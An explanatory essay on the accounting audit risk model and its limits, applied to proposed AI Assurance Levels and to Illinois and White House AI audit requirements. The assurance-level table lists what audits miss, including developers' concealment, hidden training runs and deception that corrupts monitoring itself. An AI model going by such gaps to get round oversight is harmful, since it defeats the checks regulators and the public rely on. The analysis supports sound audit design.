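# The audit risk model and the confidence behind AI assurance levels

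## What an assurance level says, and what it leaves out

The audit risk model is a formula that financial auditors use to reason about how likely they are to approve accounts that are wrong. This happens when an error arises, the company's own checks fail to catch it, and the auditor misses it too. Outsiders have rarely checked AI developers' safety claims the way accountants check a balance sheet, but there are now proposals for such audits, and one American state requires them by law. Under a proposal of January 2026, every audit report would carry an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The grades are words such as "moderate" and "high", so a regulator, an insurer or a hospital that wants to buy an AI system has to guess how much confidence each one represents.

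### Who checks what, and for whom

A financial audit is the best-known kind of assurance engagement. For most other kinds, the general standard is ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It covers work on anything except historical financial information, so it can be used to assess a company's compliance with a law. Under ISAE 3000, one party is responsible for the matter being assessed, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion, and other people, the intended users, rely on that conclusion. The practitioner measures the matter against criteria, which must be clear enough that two competent practitioners would reach much the same conclusion.

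An AI developer might claim that it tested its newest model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The developer is the responsible party, and its published testing rules are the criteria. The users of the assurance report might be a regulator, business customers or the public. If the developer had said only that it thinks hard about safety, an auditor would have almost nothing to check.

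Auditors focus on material misstatements, which are those that could reasonably be expected to change what users decide. Omissions count as misstatements too. In company accounts, auditors often start from a percentage of profit and then adjust for circumstances (a small sum can matter a great deal if it hides a bribe). An audit of an AI developer's claims has no profit figure to start from. A test report filed a day late would probably not change any reader's decision, but a test that never took place, or that staff ran on a different model from the one on sale, would. In an AI audit, a material misstatement is a false or incomplete claim, including a claim to have kept a commitment, that is serious enough to change what a reader of the audit would decide.

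ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level" and then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company followed its testing rules in all material respects. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to their attention to make them think the company had materially broken its testing rules.

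The negative form is easy to read too much into. An auditor who barely looked could sign it truthfully, so its value depends almost entirely on the work the auditor did. ISAE 3000 therefore treats a description of that work as essential to understanding the conclusion. It also requires the work to raise the users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". This is a low minimum, so acceptable engagements range widely, from those that barely meet it to those that just miss reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test selectively, rely on judgement and mostly find evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. Neither definition contains a percentage, though accountants often work with one informally.

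### What there is to audit at an AI developer

At most large AI developers, the closest thing to a set of criteria is the safety framework, a published document in which the company commits to ways of assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Illinois will require large developers to have one. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it must address catastrophic risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations, and the risks of using models inside the company.

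Some commitments are much easier to audit than others. Suppose a framework requires that, before any release, the company runs a fixed set of tests for help with biological weapons and a named officer reviews and signs the results. This release gate produces test logs, a dated signature and a dated release, and an auditor can check whether they are all there and in the right order. A promise to keep risk "acceptably low" produces no such records, and the auditor would first have to decide what it means. Frameworks contain plenty of such vague language, which is one reason outside assessors have so far mostly measured what models can do and seldom verified what companies say.

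### The four AI Assurance Levels

The policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed the four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, in January 2026. Their main worry is that an audit's findings may be correct for the system examined but misleading about the company as a whole. An auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model weights poorly defended (these are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards). Each higher level is supposed to rule out more of these mistakes and, from AAL-3 upwards, to deal with deception.

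| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
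| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, including weights and training data; authority to examine any process; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply |
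| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the cost estimates. When they wrote, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, AAL-2 achievable by about the middle of 2026, AAL-3 very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible for the time being. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (roughly, any general-purpose system within a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

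Each level also has a sample conclusion. At AAL-1, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion is again in the negative form, which suits the label "limited". At AAL-2, the auditor reports having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed the release gate for one deployment. At AAL-3, the auditor can see all major training runs and confirms that the company disclosed every run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor uses hardware checks and cryptographic records to confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat.

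These are four different claims. One is about what a model can do, another is about whether staff followed a procedure, and the last two are about what a company did with its computers. Going up a level therefore changes what the auditor can conclude as well as how sure the auditor is, so any confidence figure would have to apply to a particular claim at a particular level.

The accountants' "reasonable assurance" is also hard to place on this scale. Brundage and colleagues equate it with AAL-2 in their glossary, but the two match only loosely. International auditing standards describe reasonable assurance as a high level of assurance, and they require financial auditors to seek it against misstatements from fraud as well as from error. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 drops that assumption for most kinds of concealment, but it also requires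 things that no ordinary financial audit involves, such as continuous access to internal messages about safety. As the standards define it, reasonable assurance seems to sit between the two levels. In practice it may be nearer to AAL-2, since financial auditors have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

The definitions of the four levels express confidence only in words. An AAL-1 auditor has "some degree of confidence", and an AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true". The glossary, which also gives no probabilities, defines a level as how confident a sceptical outsider can be, given the auditor's access, evidence and methods. The level depends on the auditor's time, access, techniques and independence, and the definition does not include how often audits of that kind reach wrong conclusions.

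The levels improve on the older accounting terms in one way, by spelling out what the reader has to take on trust. A clean AAL-2 report deserves confidence if the sampled areas are typical of the rest and the company is not trying to deceive the auditor. The reader has to judge how likely those conditions are to hold, so someone who already distrusts the company will get less from the same report than someone who does not. Brundage and colleagues accept this when they write that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high.

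### Who now needs to know what a level is worth

Illinois has the first law in the United States that requires large AI developers to undergo third-party audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first count as large, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

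The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law. That phrase concerns materiality, or how far a developer may fall short before the answer becomes no, and doesn't specify how sure the auditor must be. An auditor could write "substantially complied" after three weeks of reading documents or after a year inside the company, and a reader could not tell which from the phrase alone.

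Some duties are much easier to check than others. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good grounds to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. If the company recorded the incident, an auditor can compare the time in that record with the time of the report. Finding an incident that nobody recorded is harder, and would require the kind of access that separates the higher assurance levels from the lower.

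The auditor's access and source of payment partly indicate the assurance level. McDermott describes a right to reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, which is more than the limited set of internal documents available at AAL-1. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee cannot depend on the result and the two can have no other financial ties. The AAL scheme requires someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit. An Illinois audit paid for by the developer could therefore reach AAL-2 at most, however thorough it was.

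The White House accord of 29 September 2026 creates a second, looser demand for auditors. President Trump signed the one-page document with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agree to put controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as voluntary and not legally enforceable.

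IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the outsider's job as assessing whether the safeguards are working. This is a harder question than the one in Illinois, because a company can comply with every rule in its framework and still have safeguards that fail. The words "auditor or evaluator" also cover two different jobs, since an auditor checks a company's claims against criteria, while an evaluator may only measure how a model behaves. The accord promises the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the terms that IANS and Hindustan Times report do not include a level of assurance. A short AAL-1 engagement and a multiyear AAL-3 one would both seem to satisfy them.

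An insurer setting a premium needs to know how often a clean report at a given level would conceal a material misstatement. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will give insurers quantifiable data, but they call their levels preliminary sketches and leave a more rigorous specification to later policy analysis. The checks they suggest include testing whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and having a second team repeat an audit with equivalent access. These checks would produce some figures, but two teams can agree because they share a blind spot. There is also no long record of AI audits yet from which to count failures. Financial auditors can't count the errors they missed either, so they estimate the components of the risk separately and combine them. What would it take to put a number on an AI Assurance Level in the same way?

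## How the accounting formula works

Financial auditors estimate the risk of approving bad accounts by multiplying three other risks:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Auditors usually apply the model to one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single claim within the accounts, such as the claim that customers owe the company the sums it lists as receivables. Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises in that claim, before the auditor considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent or correct the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures then miss it.

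The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, so each applies only to cases in which something has already gone wrong. Let M stand for a material misstatement arising, C for the controls failing to stop it, and D for the auditor missing it. The formula is then:

audit risk = P(M) × P(C | M) × P(D | M and C)

The vertical bar means "given". This product is the probability that all three failures occur, as long as the auditor has estimated each factor assuming that the earlier failures have occurred.

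Suppose 1,000 equally risky assertions have an inherent risk of 80 per cent, a control risk of 50 per cent and a detection risk of 12.5 per cent. Material misstatements arise in 800 of them. The companies' controls stop 400 and let 400 through. The auditors catch 350 of those and miss 50, so 50 of the original 1,000 assertions, or 5 per cent, wrongly receive a clean opinion.

### Whose risks they are

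The first two factors belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. *International Standard on Auditing 200* (ISA 200), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), calls them "the entity's risks" because they exist whether or not anyone carries out an audit.

Inherent risk varies a good deal from one assertion to another. Complicated calculations are more likely to be wrong than simple ones, and figures based on estimates are riskier than those based on routine records. Cash carries more inherent risk than a coal inventory because it is easier to steal. Outside events can also raise inherent risk. For example, a new technology can make a company's inventory obsolete while the books still show it at full value.

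A company can lower its control risk by designing better controls and making sure staff carry them out. It can't eliminate the risk, because people make mistakes, employees can collude to get around controls, and senior managers can override them.

Detection risk is the only risk in the formula that the auditor controls. It depends on which tests the auditor chooses and how carefully the audit team performs them. If the auditor thinks the company's own risks are high, the only remedy within the audit is to lower detection risk by gathering more or better evidence.

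### Where the formula came from

Auditors tested samples of transactions long before they agreed on how to decide how many to test. According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), some textbooks of the 1910s and 1920s suggested testing less where a company had good internal checks, but few auditors did so until the 1930s. In 1955 the institute published a study in which several accountants planned the audit of the same company. Their views on sample sizes were somewhat similar but showed no clear pattern.

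The AICPA's standards included a formula for controlling audit risk before 1981, as Roberts (1980) noted in *Controlling Audit Risks*. The best-known version appeared in an appendix to the AICPA's SAS 39, *Audit sampling* (1981). It multiplied control risk by two kinds of detection risk to get "ultimate risk", with no factor for inherent risk. One was the chance that analytical procedures, which compare figures that ought to move together (such as this year's sales and last year's), would miss a misstatement. The other was the chance that tests of details, in which the auditor checks individual items, would also miss it.

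SAS 47, the AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983), made inherent risk a separate component and replaced the term "ultimate risk" with "audit risk". *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) shows how this could make a large difference to the amount of testing. Suppose that controls would miss 30 per cent of material errors, analytical procedures 40 per cent of the rest, and tests of details 25 per cent of those remaining. The SAS 39 formula multiplies these figures to give a risk of 3 per cent. If the auditor adds an inherent risk of 25 per cent, multiplying it by the figures for controls and analytical procedures also gives 3 per cent, so the auditor could reach the same target without any tests of details. Leslie, who worked at the accounting firm Clarkson Gordon, thought such a large reduction unjustified.

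The AICPA later replaced SAS 47 with *SAS No. 107*. A regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), now sets the auditing rules for listed American companies. It kept an amended version of SAS 47, *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, until new standards replaced it for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2010. One of these, *AS 1101*, now defines audit risk.

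AS 1101 and ISA 200 both state that audit risk "is a function of" detection risk and the risk of material misstatement, which consists of inherent and control risk. The higher the risk of material misstatement, the lower detection risk has to be. Multiplication has this property, but so do many other rules, and neither standard tells auditors to multiply. ISA 200 describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", and mentions a mathematical model only as something that some auditors find useful in planning.

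The current American sampling standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, still includes the multiplication in its appendix. This four-factor version splits detection risk between analytical procedures and tests of details, as SAS 39 did. The appendix describes it as an optional aid that is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every factor that matters.

An auditor needs some view of each factor to use the model. For years the international standards let auditors assess inherent and control risk together. The 2019 revision of ISA 315, the basis for Singapore's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (ISCA, 2021), requires them to assess the two separately. This brings practice closer to the formula, although the official definition does not include it.

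### Solving for detection risk

In planning, the auditor runs the formula backwards. The auditor first decides how much audit risk is acceptable, then assesses inherent and control risk, and works out how much detection risk that leaves:

detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

The appendix to SAS 39 used 5 per cent as the acceptable audit risk, apparently only as an illustration. But three years later, Leslie observed that it seemed to have become a standard.

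For example, an auditor might aim for an audit risk of 5 per cent at a company with a large balance of receivables. Many of the sums are in dispute, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 80 per cent. The company checks its invoices against delivery records, and the auditor judges that this would stop about half of any material misstatements, which makes control risk 50 per cent. The allowable detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent. The auditor can therefore use tests that would miss up to one in eight of the material misstatements that get past the company's checks.

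If the auditor does not rely on the company's controls, control risk is set at 100 per cent. Detection risk then has to be 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 1.00) = 0.0625, or 6.25 per cent, so the tests may miss only one in sixteen material misstatements. An auditor who relies on a single sample and expects to find no errors in it would have to examine about a third more items.

The same calculation for other assessments, again with a 5 per cent target, gives these limits on detection risk:

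| Inherent risk | Control risk 100% | Control risk 50% | Control risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | No limit |

In the bottom right-hand corner, inherent and control risk multiply to only 4 per cent, which already meets the target. By the formula alone, the auditor could sign without testing the receivables. The amended SAS 47 text ruled this out. The PCAOB version called it inappropriate to rely completely on the assessments of inherent and control risk where material misstatements could exist. This seems sensible, because those assessments are the auditor's opinions about the company, and an auditor who tested nothing could not discover that they were wrong.

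Once the auditor has a figure for detection risk, they use it to plan the tests. The standards describe adjusting the nature, timing and extent of those tests. For receivables, the auditor might ask customers in writing what they owe, because their replies are stronger evidence than the company's own copies of its invoices. The auditor might also do this at the year end instead of two months earlier, so that there is less time afterwards for the balance to go wrong, or write to more customers. Only the number of customers has an obvious numerical link to detection risk. The auditor mostly has to judge how much a better kind of test or a later date reduces that risk.

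The auditor can also divide the allowance between tests. If analytical procedures would miss half of the misstatements that get past the controls, the tests of details can miss a quarter of the misstatements that remain, since 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125.

### Why auditors test controls before counting on them

In the receivables example, halving control risk doubled the detection risk that the auditor could accept. An auditor who overestimates the controls will therefore do too little testing. If the invoice check misses 80 per cent of misstatements instead of the assumed 50, the planned tests would leave an audit risk of 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.125, or 8 per cent, and the auditor could not tell this from the calculation.

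For this reason, the PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires auditors to have evidence of both a control's design and its operation before they assess control risk below the maximum. For the invoice check, they need evidence that it could catch an invoice for goods that never left the warehouse, and that a competent person actually carried it out. The evidence must cover the whole period for which the auditor relies on the control, so evidence that staff performed the check properly until June does not justify relying on it in December.

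Asking staff about a control provides the weakest evidence and is never enough on its own. Watching them perform it is better, inspecting the documents it produces is better still, and independently performing the control again is usually best.

An auditor who finds no errors when testing the accounts can't conclude from this that the controls work. There may have been no errors for the controls to catch, or the auditor may have missed some. An auditor who lowered the assessment of control risk because the tests found no errors, and then used the lower figure to justify having done so few tests, would be counting the same evidence twice.

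Control risk also differs from the rate at which staff skip a control. A payment without the required signature may still be proper. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors therefore expect misstatements to be less common than control lapses. An auditor who finds that staff skipped a check 5 per cent of the time still has to judge how that affects the chance of a material misstatement getting through.

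An auditor doesn't have to test controls for every assertion. If the testing would take more effort than it saved, the auditor can leave control risk at 100 per cent and examine the accounts more thoroughly.

### Why inherent risk is often 100 per cent

Many auditors similarly set inherent risk at 100 per cent. Taken literally, this means that a material misstatement is certain to arise, which hardly anyone believes. A footnote in SAS 39, which Leslie quotes, explained that the standard's model implicitly set inherent risk at 100 per cent because it was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, "although audit experience indicates clearly that it is substantially lower". SAS 47 still required auditors to use the maximum if assessing inherent risk would take more effort than it saved, and the later version of its text required an appropriate basis for anything lower.

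Assessing inherent risk below 100 per cent often saves little work. In the receivables example, raising inherent risk from 80 to 100 per cent lowers the allowable detection risk from 12.5 to 10 per cent. With a single sample and no expected errors, the auditor then has to test only about a tenth more items. Collecting evidence to defend the 80 per cent figure could easily take more work than testing those extra items.

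For a very safe assertion, the saving would be much larger. With inherent risk at 20 per cent, the auditor could accept detection risk of 50 per cent and examine fewer than a third as many items as with inherent risk at 100 per cent. But this saving can also tempt an auditor under pressure to cut fees to choose a low figure. Leslie reports that some members of the institute's task force on audit risk feared that auditors in competitive situations would "fall back" on inherent risk to justify doing less work. Leslie shared the concern but still thought auditors had to address inherent risk, because ignoring it meant leaving out something they knew about the company.

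### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

An auditor can miss a misstatement in two ways. The first, called sampling risk, is that the sample may happen to leave out the misstated items. If 30 of a company's 1,000 invoices are false, a sample of 20 might easily contain none of them. This risk shrinks as the sample grows.

The second is that the test itself fails. The auditor may have chosen the wrong procedure, carried out the right one badly, or failed to recognize a false document. This is non-sampling risk, and it would remain even if the auditor examined every item. The PCAOB's *Audit Sampling*, an earlier version of the current standard, gives the example of an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in the company's records. However many customers reply, this cannot be relied on to reveal debts that the company never recorded. According to Roberts, sampling risk depends on how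 much evidence the auditor obtains, and non-sampling risk on how competent that evidence is.

Accountants have good mathematics for sampling risk but very little for non-sampling risk. The appendix to AS 2315 assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible because firms have quality controls such as planning and supervision. The formula's result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the auditor's test of receivables cannot detect the misstatement, whatever the sample size. To keep total detection risk at 12.5 per cent, the auditor would have to reduce sampling risk to about 2.8 per cent, since 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.028) is roughly 0.125. If the auditor had given no credit for controls and needed detection risk of 6.25 per cent, no sample would be large enough, and the auditor would need a different test.

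None of the three factors measures the chance that an auditor finds a misstatement and signs anyway, perhaps to keep the client. The amended SAS 47 text excluded this case by defining audit risk as the risk that an auditor "may unknowingly fail" to modify the opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. The definitions in AS 1101 and ISA 200 omit "unknowingly" and cover any inappropriate opinion on misstated accounts, including one the auditor knows is wrong.

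### Better for planning than for judging results

At the planning stage, the formula only has to help the auditor decide how much work to do. Rough figures are good enough for this, and cautious ones are safe, because an auditor who overstates inherent or control risk just does extra tests. The formula also makes the auditor consider the tests together. A small sample of receivables is hard to justify if the controls are weak and no other test would detect the same errors.

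The formula has no term for the test results, so the auditor has to interpret them separately. Suppose the auditor assumed that the company's controls would stop half of all material misstatements, but the sample contained far more errors than that assumption would suggest. The formula would still produce 5 per cent from the original figures, even though the original control risk was probably too low. Under the PCAOB's earlier sampling standard, an auditor in this position was to revise the risk assessments and consider changing any other tests that depended on them.

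The 5 per cent in the plan is the chance, before any testing, that a misstatement will arise and go undetected by both the controls and the auditor. Someone reading a clean opinion wants to know the posterior risk, which is the chance that the accounts are wrong given that the auditor has found nothing. This can be several times the planned figure if misstatements were likely before testing. Setting both inherent and control risk at 100 per cent is a sensible way to plan enough tests, but an auditor who took those figures literally would start out certain that there was a material misstatement. If the tests then found nothing, the auditor would have to conclude that they had missed it.

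Leslie argued that auditors should plan with a model consistent with the one they will need once they have the evidence, so he rejected the defence that the formula was offered only for planning. He warned that auditors may otherwise meet their target risk on paper while the actual risk is much higher. He seems right about this danger, but auditors can still use the simple formula to decide how much to test, as long as nobody presents the planned 5 per cent as the chance that the finished accounts are wrong.

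## Where multiplying the risks goes wrong

The audit risk formula gives the right answer only if each figure allows for the failures that came before it. In 1983 the accounting researchers Cushing and Loebbecke warned that auditors could easily get this wrong and accept far more risk than they had planned. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches* (Prinsloo, 2008) traces their critique and the research that followed. Later researchers also questioned whether an auditor can put a fixed number on each risk.

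### When the same problem defeats both checks

Suppose a company's controls miss 20 per cent of material misstatements, and the auditor's tests would also miss 20 per cent. If the two fail independently, 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 per cent, of material misstatements get past both.

Now suppose that one misstatement in ten is certain to escape both the controls and the auditor, perhaps because the company and the auditor rely on the same faulty sales database. Out of 900 misstatements, 90 are of this kind. To keep the overall miss rates at 20 per cent, the controls and the auditor must each miss another 90 of the remaining 810, or one in nine. If those other failures are independent, both miss the same 10 of the 810. Adding these to the first 90 means that 100 of the 900 misstatements, or 11 per cent, escape both.

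The formula can produce this answer too, but only if detection risk is measured on the misstatements that the controls let through. The auditor misses 100 of those 180, so detection risk is 56 per cent, although the auditor misses only 20 per cent of misstatements overall. We can't calculate the 56 per cent from the two overall failure rates. They are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero, if the auditor catches everything that the controls miss, to 20 per cent, if both always miss the same misstatements.

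Cushing and Loebbecke identified several ways the risks depend on each other. For example, when auditors compare this year's figures with last year's, they assume that last year's were right and that nobody has adjusted this year's to look normal. Both assumptions are reasonable only if the controls are good. In 1991, Morton and Felix added that management's integrity affects all three risks. Dishonest managers are more likely to misstate the accounts, and they can override controls and mislead the auditor.

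Weak controls also make errors and theft more likely. For example, an employee who both handles and records cash can easily steal it. The official definitions leave controls out of inherent risk to avoid this overlap. But as the accounting researcher William Waller pointed out in 1993, auditors usually know something about a company's controls when they assess inherent risk, so they may not be able to ignore them.

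This can lead an auditor to count the same control twice. Suppose 40 of 100 similar claims would be wrong without controls. The controls prevent 20 of these errors and correct another 10, leaving 10. Inherent risk is therefore 40 per cent, control risk is 25 per cent, and their product is 10 per cent. But an auditor looking at past records sees only the 20 errors that occurred. If the auditor takes 20 per cent as the inherent risk and multiplies it by 25 per cent, the result is 5 per cent, half the true figure.

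The usual fix is to assess each risk given the ones before it. In Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler give the example of two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently riskier. They argue that the riskier firm should also have a higher control risk, because more misstatements give the same controls more chances to fail. If a control misses one misstatement in ten, a firm with a single misstatement has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. A firm with five has a 41 per cent chance of missing at least one, if the failures are independent.

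This makes the formula correct in principle, but someone still has to supply the conditional figures. An auditor who does not know about the faulty database has no reason to raise detection risk from 20 to 56 per cent. Cushing and Loebbecke recommended cautious estimates, which help when the auditor is unsure about a known weakness. For unknown weaknesses, tests that would fail for different reasons from the company's controls are probably more useful. Asking customers what they owe, for instance, does not depend on the company's database being right.

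### Many small risks add up

An audit risk of 5 per cent usually applies to a single assertion, and a set of accounts contains many. If an audit covers twenty independent assertions, each with a 5 per cent chance of containing an undetected misstatement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

In practice the claims are often connected. *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* notes that double-entry bookkeeping links the accounts in a balance sheet to streams of transactions. A fictitious sale, for example, inflates both revenue and receivables. The overall risk would be 5 per cent if all twenty claims were always right or wrong together, and 100 per cent if no two of them ever went wrong at the same time. The auditor can't determine from the individual figures where between these extremes the overall risk lies.

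One solution is to divide the allowed risk among the claims. An auditor who wants an overall risk of at most 5 per cent can allow each of the twenty claims 0.25 per cent. This works however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. But each claim then needs a larger sample, with about twice as many items as at 5 per cent if the auditor does not rely on low inherent or control risk and expects to find no errors. Dividing the risk also leaves hardly any room for non-sampling risk, since even a 1 per cent chance that a test cannot detect the misstatement would exceed the 0.25 per cent allowed for each claim.

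The auditor can save a little by dividing the allowance unevenly. Suppose two claims share a 5 per cent allowance and need similar samples, but each item costs four times as much to check for the first claim as for the second. The cheapest division gives 4 per cent to the first claim and 1 per cent to the second, which costs about 5 per cent less than an even split.

Financial auditors also set a lower limit on errors in each account than in the accounts as a whole. If $1 million is material for the whole company, twenty accounts could each be overstated by $100,000, which is below that limit, but by $2 million in total. A lower limit for each account reduces this danger, but halving the limit roughly doubles the sample needed when the auditor expects no errors. Cushing and Loebbecke thought that auditors would need to set both an acceptable risk and a material amount at every level, from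 the individual test to the full accounts, but found that the model had not been developed in nearly this much detail.

Risk can also build up when an auditor tests one claim repeatedly. The researcher William Kinney warned in 1983 that auditors who extend a sample after a bad result may take more risk than the formula gives. Suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing a misstated balance. If the auditor would retest a failed balance once with a fresh sample and accept a pass, the overall chance of wrongly accepting the balance is 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.10), or 19 per cent.

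Aldersley, who defended the model in 1989, replied that auditors who see signs of a misstatement don't simply try again; they investigate and have it corrected. That is what should happen, but the reply assumes that the investigation always finds the misstatement. An auditor under pressure to finish might also accept the second sample and explain away the first.

### When the auditor does not know

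An auditor new to a company may have no idea how likely its receivables are to be wrong, but a probability model still needs a figure. If the auditor chooses 50 per cent, the model treats a claim nobody has examined the same as one that years of experience show to be wrong half the time.

Srivastava and Shafer (2008), in *Belief-Function Formulas for Audit Risk*, offer an alternative that keeps ignorance separate from doubt. In their approach, evidence can support a claim, support its opposite, or leave the matter open. "Belief" in a claim is the support the evidence gives it. The claim's "plausibility" is 100 per cent minus the support for its opposite, so it measures how far the evidence fails to rule the claim out. They treat audit risk as the plausibility of a material misstatement.

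For example, an auditor judges that a company's monthly reconciliations give 60 per cent support to the claim that receivables are correct, and finds nothing to suggest that receivables are wrong. The auditor's belief in a misstatement is therefore zero, but the plausibility of a misstatement is 40 per cent, because the remaining 40 per cent of the support is uncommitted. In an ordinary probability model, an auditor who was 60 per cent sure that receivables were correct would have to be 40 per cent sure that they were wrong.

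The auditor then writes to customers, and their replies independently give 50 per cent support to the same claim. Half of the uncommitted 40 per cent moves to the claim, which raises belief in it to 80 per cent and lowers the plausibility of a misstatement to 20 per cent. This 20 per cent is still the product of 40 per cent and 50 per cent, but it now represents a plausibility.

Interpreting inherent risk as a plausibility makes better sense of the common practice of setting it at 100 per cent. The figure then means only that the auditor has no evidence against a misstatement, which is usually what the auditor has in mind.

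It does not correct for dependence, however. If the reconciliations and the customers' replies shared a source of error, multiplying them would exaggerate their combined strength, just as multiplying probabilities would. The rule for combining evidence is also disputed. *Statistical evidence and belief functions*, a philosophical critique of Shafer's theory, challenges the rule's adequacy as a substitute for the ordinary Bayesian method of updating probabilities.

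There is also little evidence that switching methods changes auditors' judgements much. In an experiment, 48 experienced auditors assessing audit evidence made essentially the same risk assessments whether they used beliefs or probabilities. Anyone who has to price the risk may also find a range from zero to 20 per cent less useful than a single estimate, even if the range reflects the uncertainty better.

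### When the company reacts to the audit

In *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019) consider it reasonable to assume that an audit has no effect on honest mistakes, but naive to assume the same about fraud. A manager who falsifies an invoice may well take the audit plan into account, whereas a clerk who types the wrong amount does not.

Fellingham and Newman introduced an influential model of this problem in 1985. As *Optimal dynamic auditing based on game theory* (Anastasopoulos and Asteriou, 2019) describes it, the client chooses how much effort to put into eliminating misstatements, and the auditor chooses how much to put into detecting them. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

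A simpler game shows why this matters for the formula. A manager decides whether to misreport, and an auditor chooses between a thorough audit, which always catches a misstatement, and a light one, which never does. The thorough audit costs an extra $100,000, and missing a misstatement costs the auditor $1 million. The manager gains $200,000 from undetected misreporting and loses $800,000 if caught.

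If the auditor were always thorough, the manager would never misreport, and the auditor would be wasting $100,000 each time. If the auditor always did a light audit, the manager would always misreport. The only stable outcome is for both to vary their choices unpredictably. The manager misreports 10 per cent of the time, which makes the auditor's expected loss from a light audit equal to the extra cost of a thorough one. The auditor is thorough 20 per cent of the time, which makes the manager's expected gain from misreporting zero. A misstatement goes undetected whenever the manager misreports and the auditor does a light audit, so audit risk is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 per cent.

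An auditor who took the 10 per cent as a fixed inherent risk might decide that light audits were enough. Once the manager realized this, the rate of misreporting would rise to 100 per cent, and the estimate behind the auditor's plan would no longer be correct.

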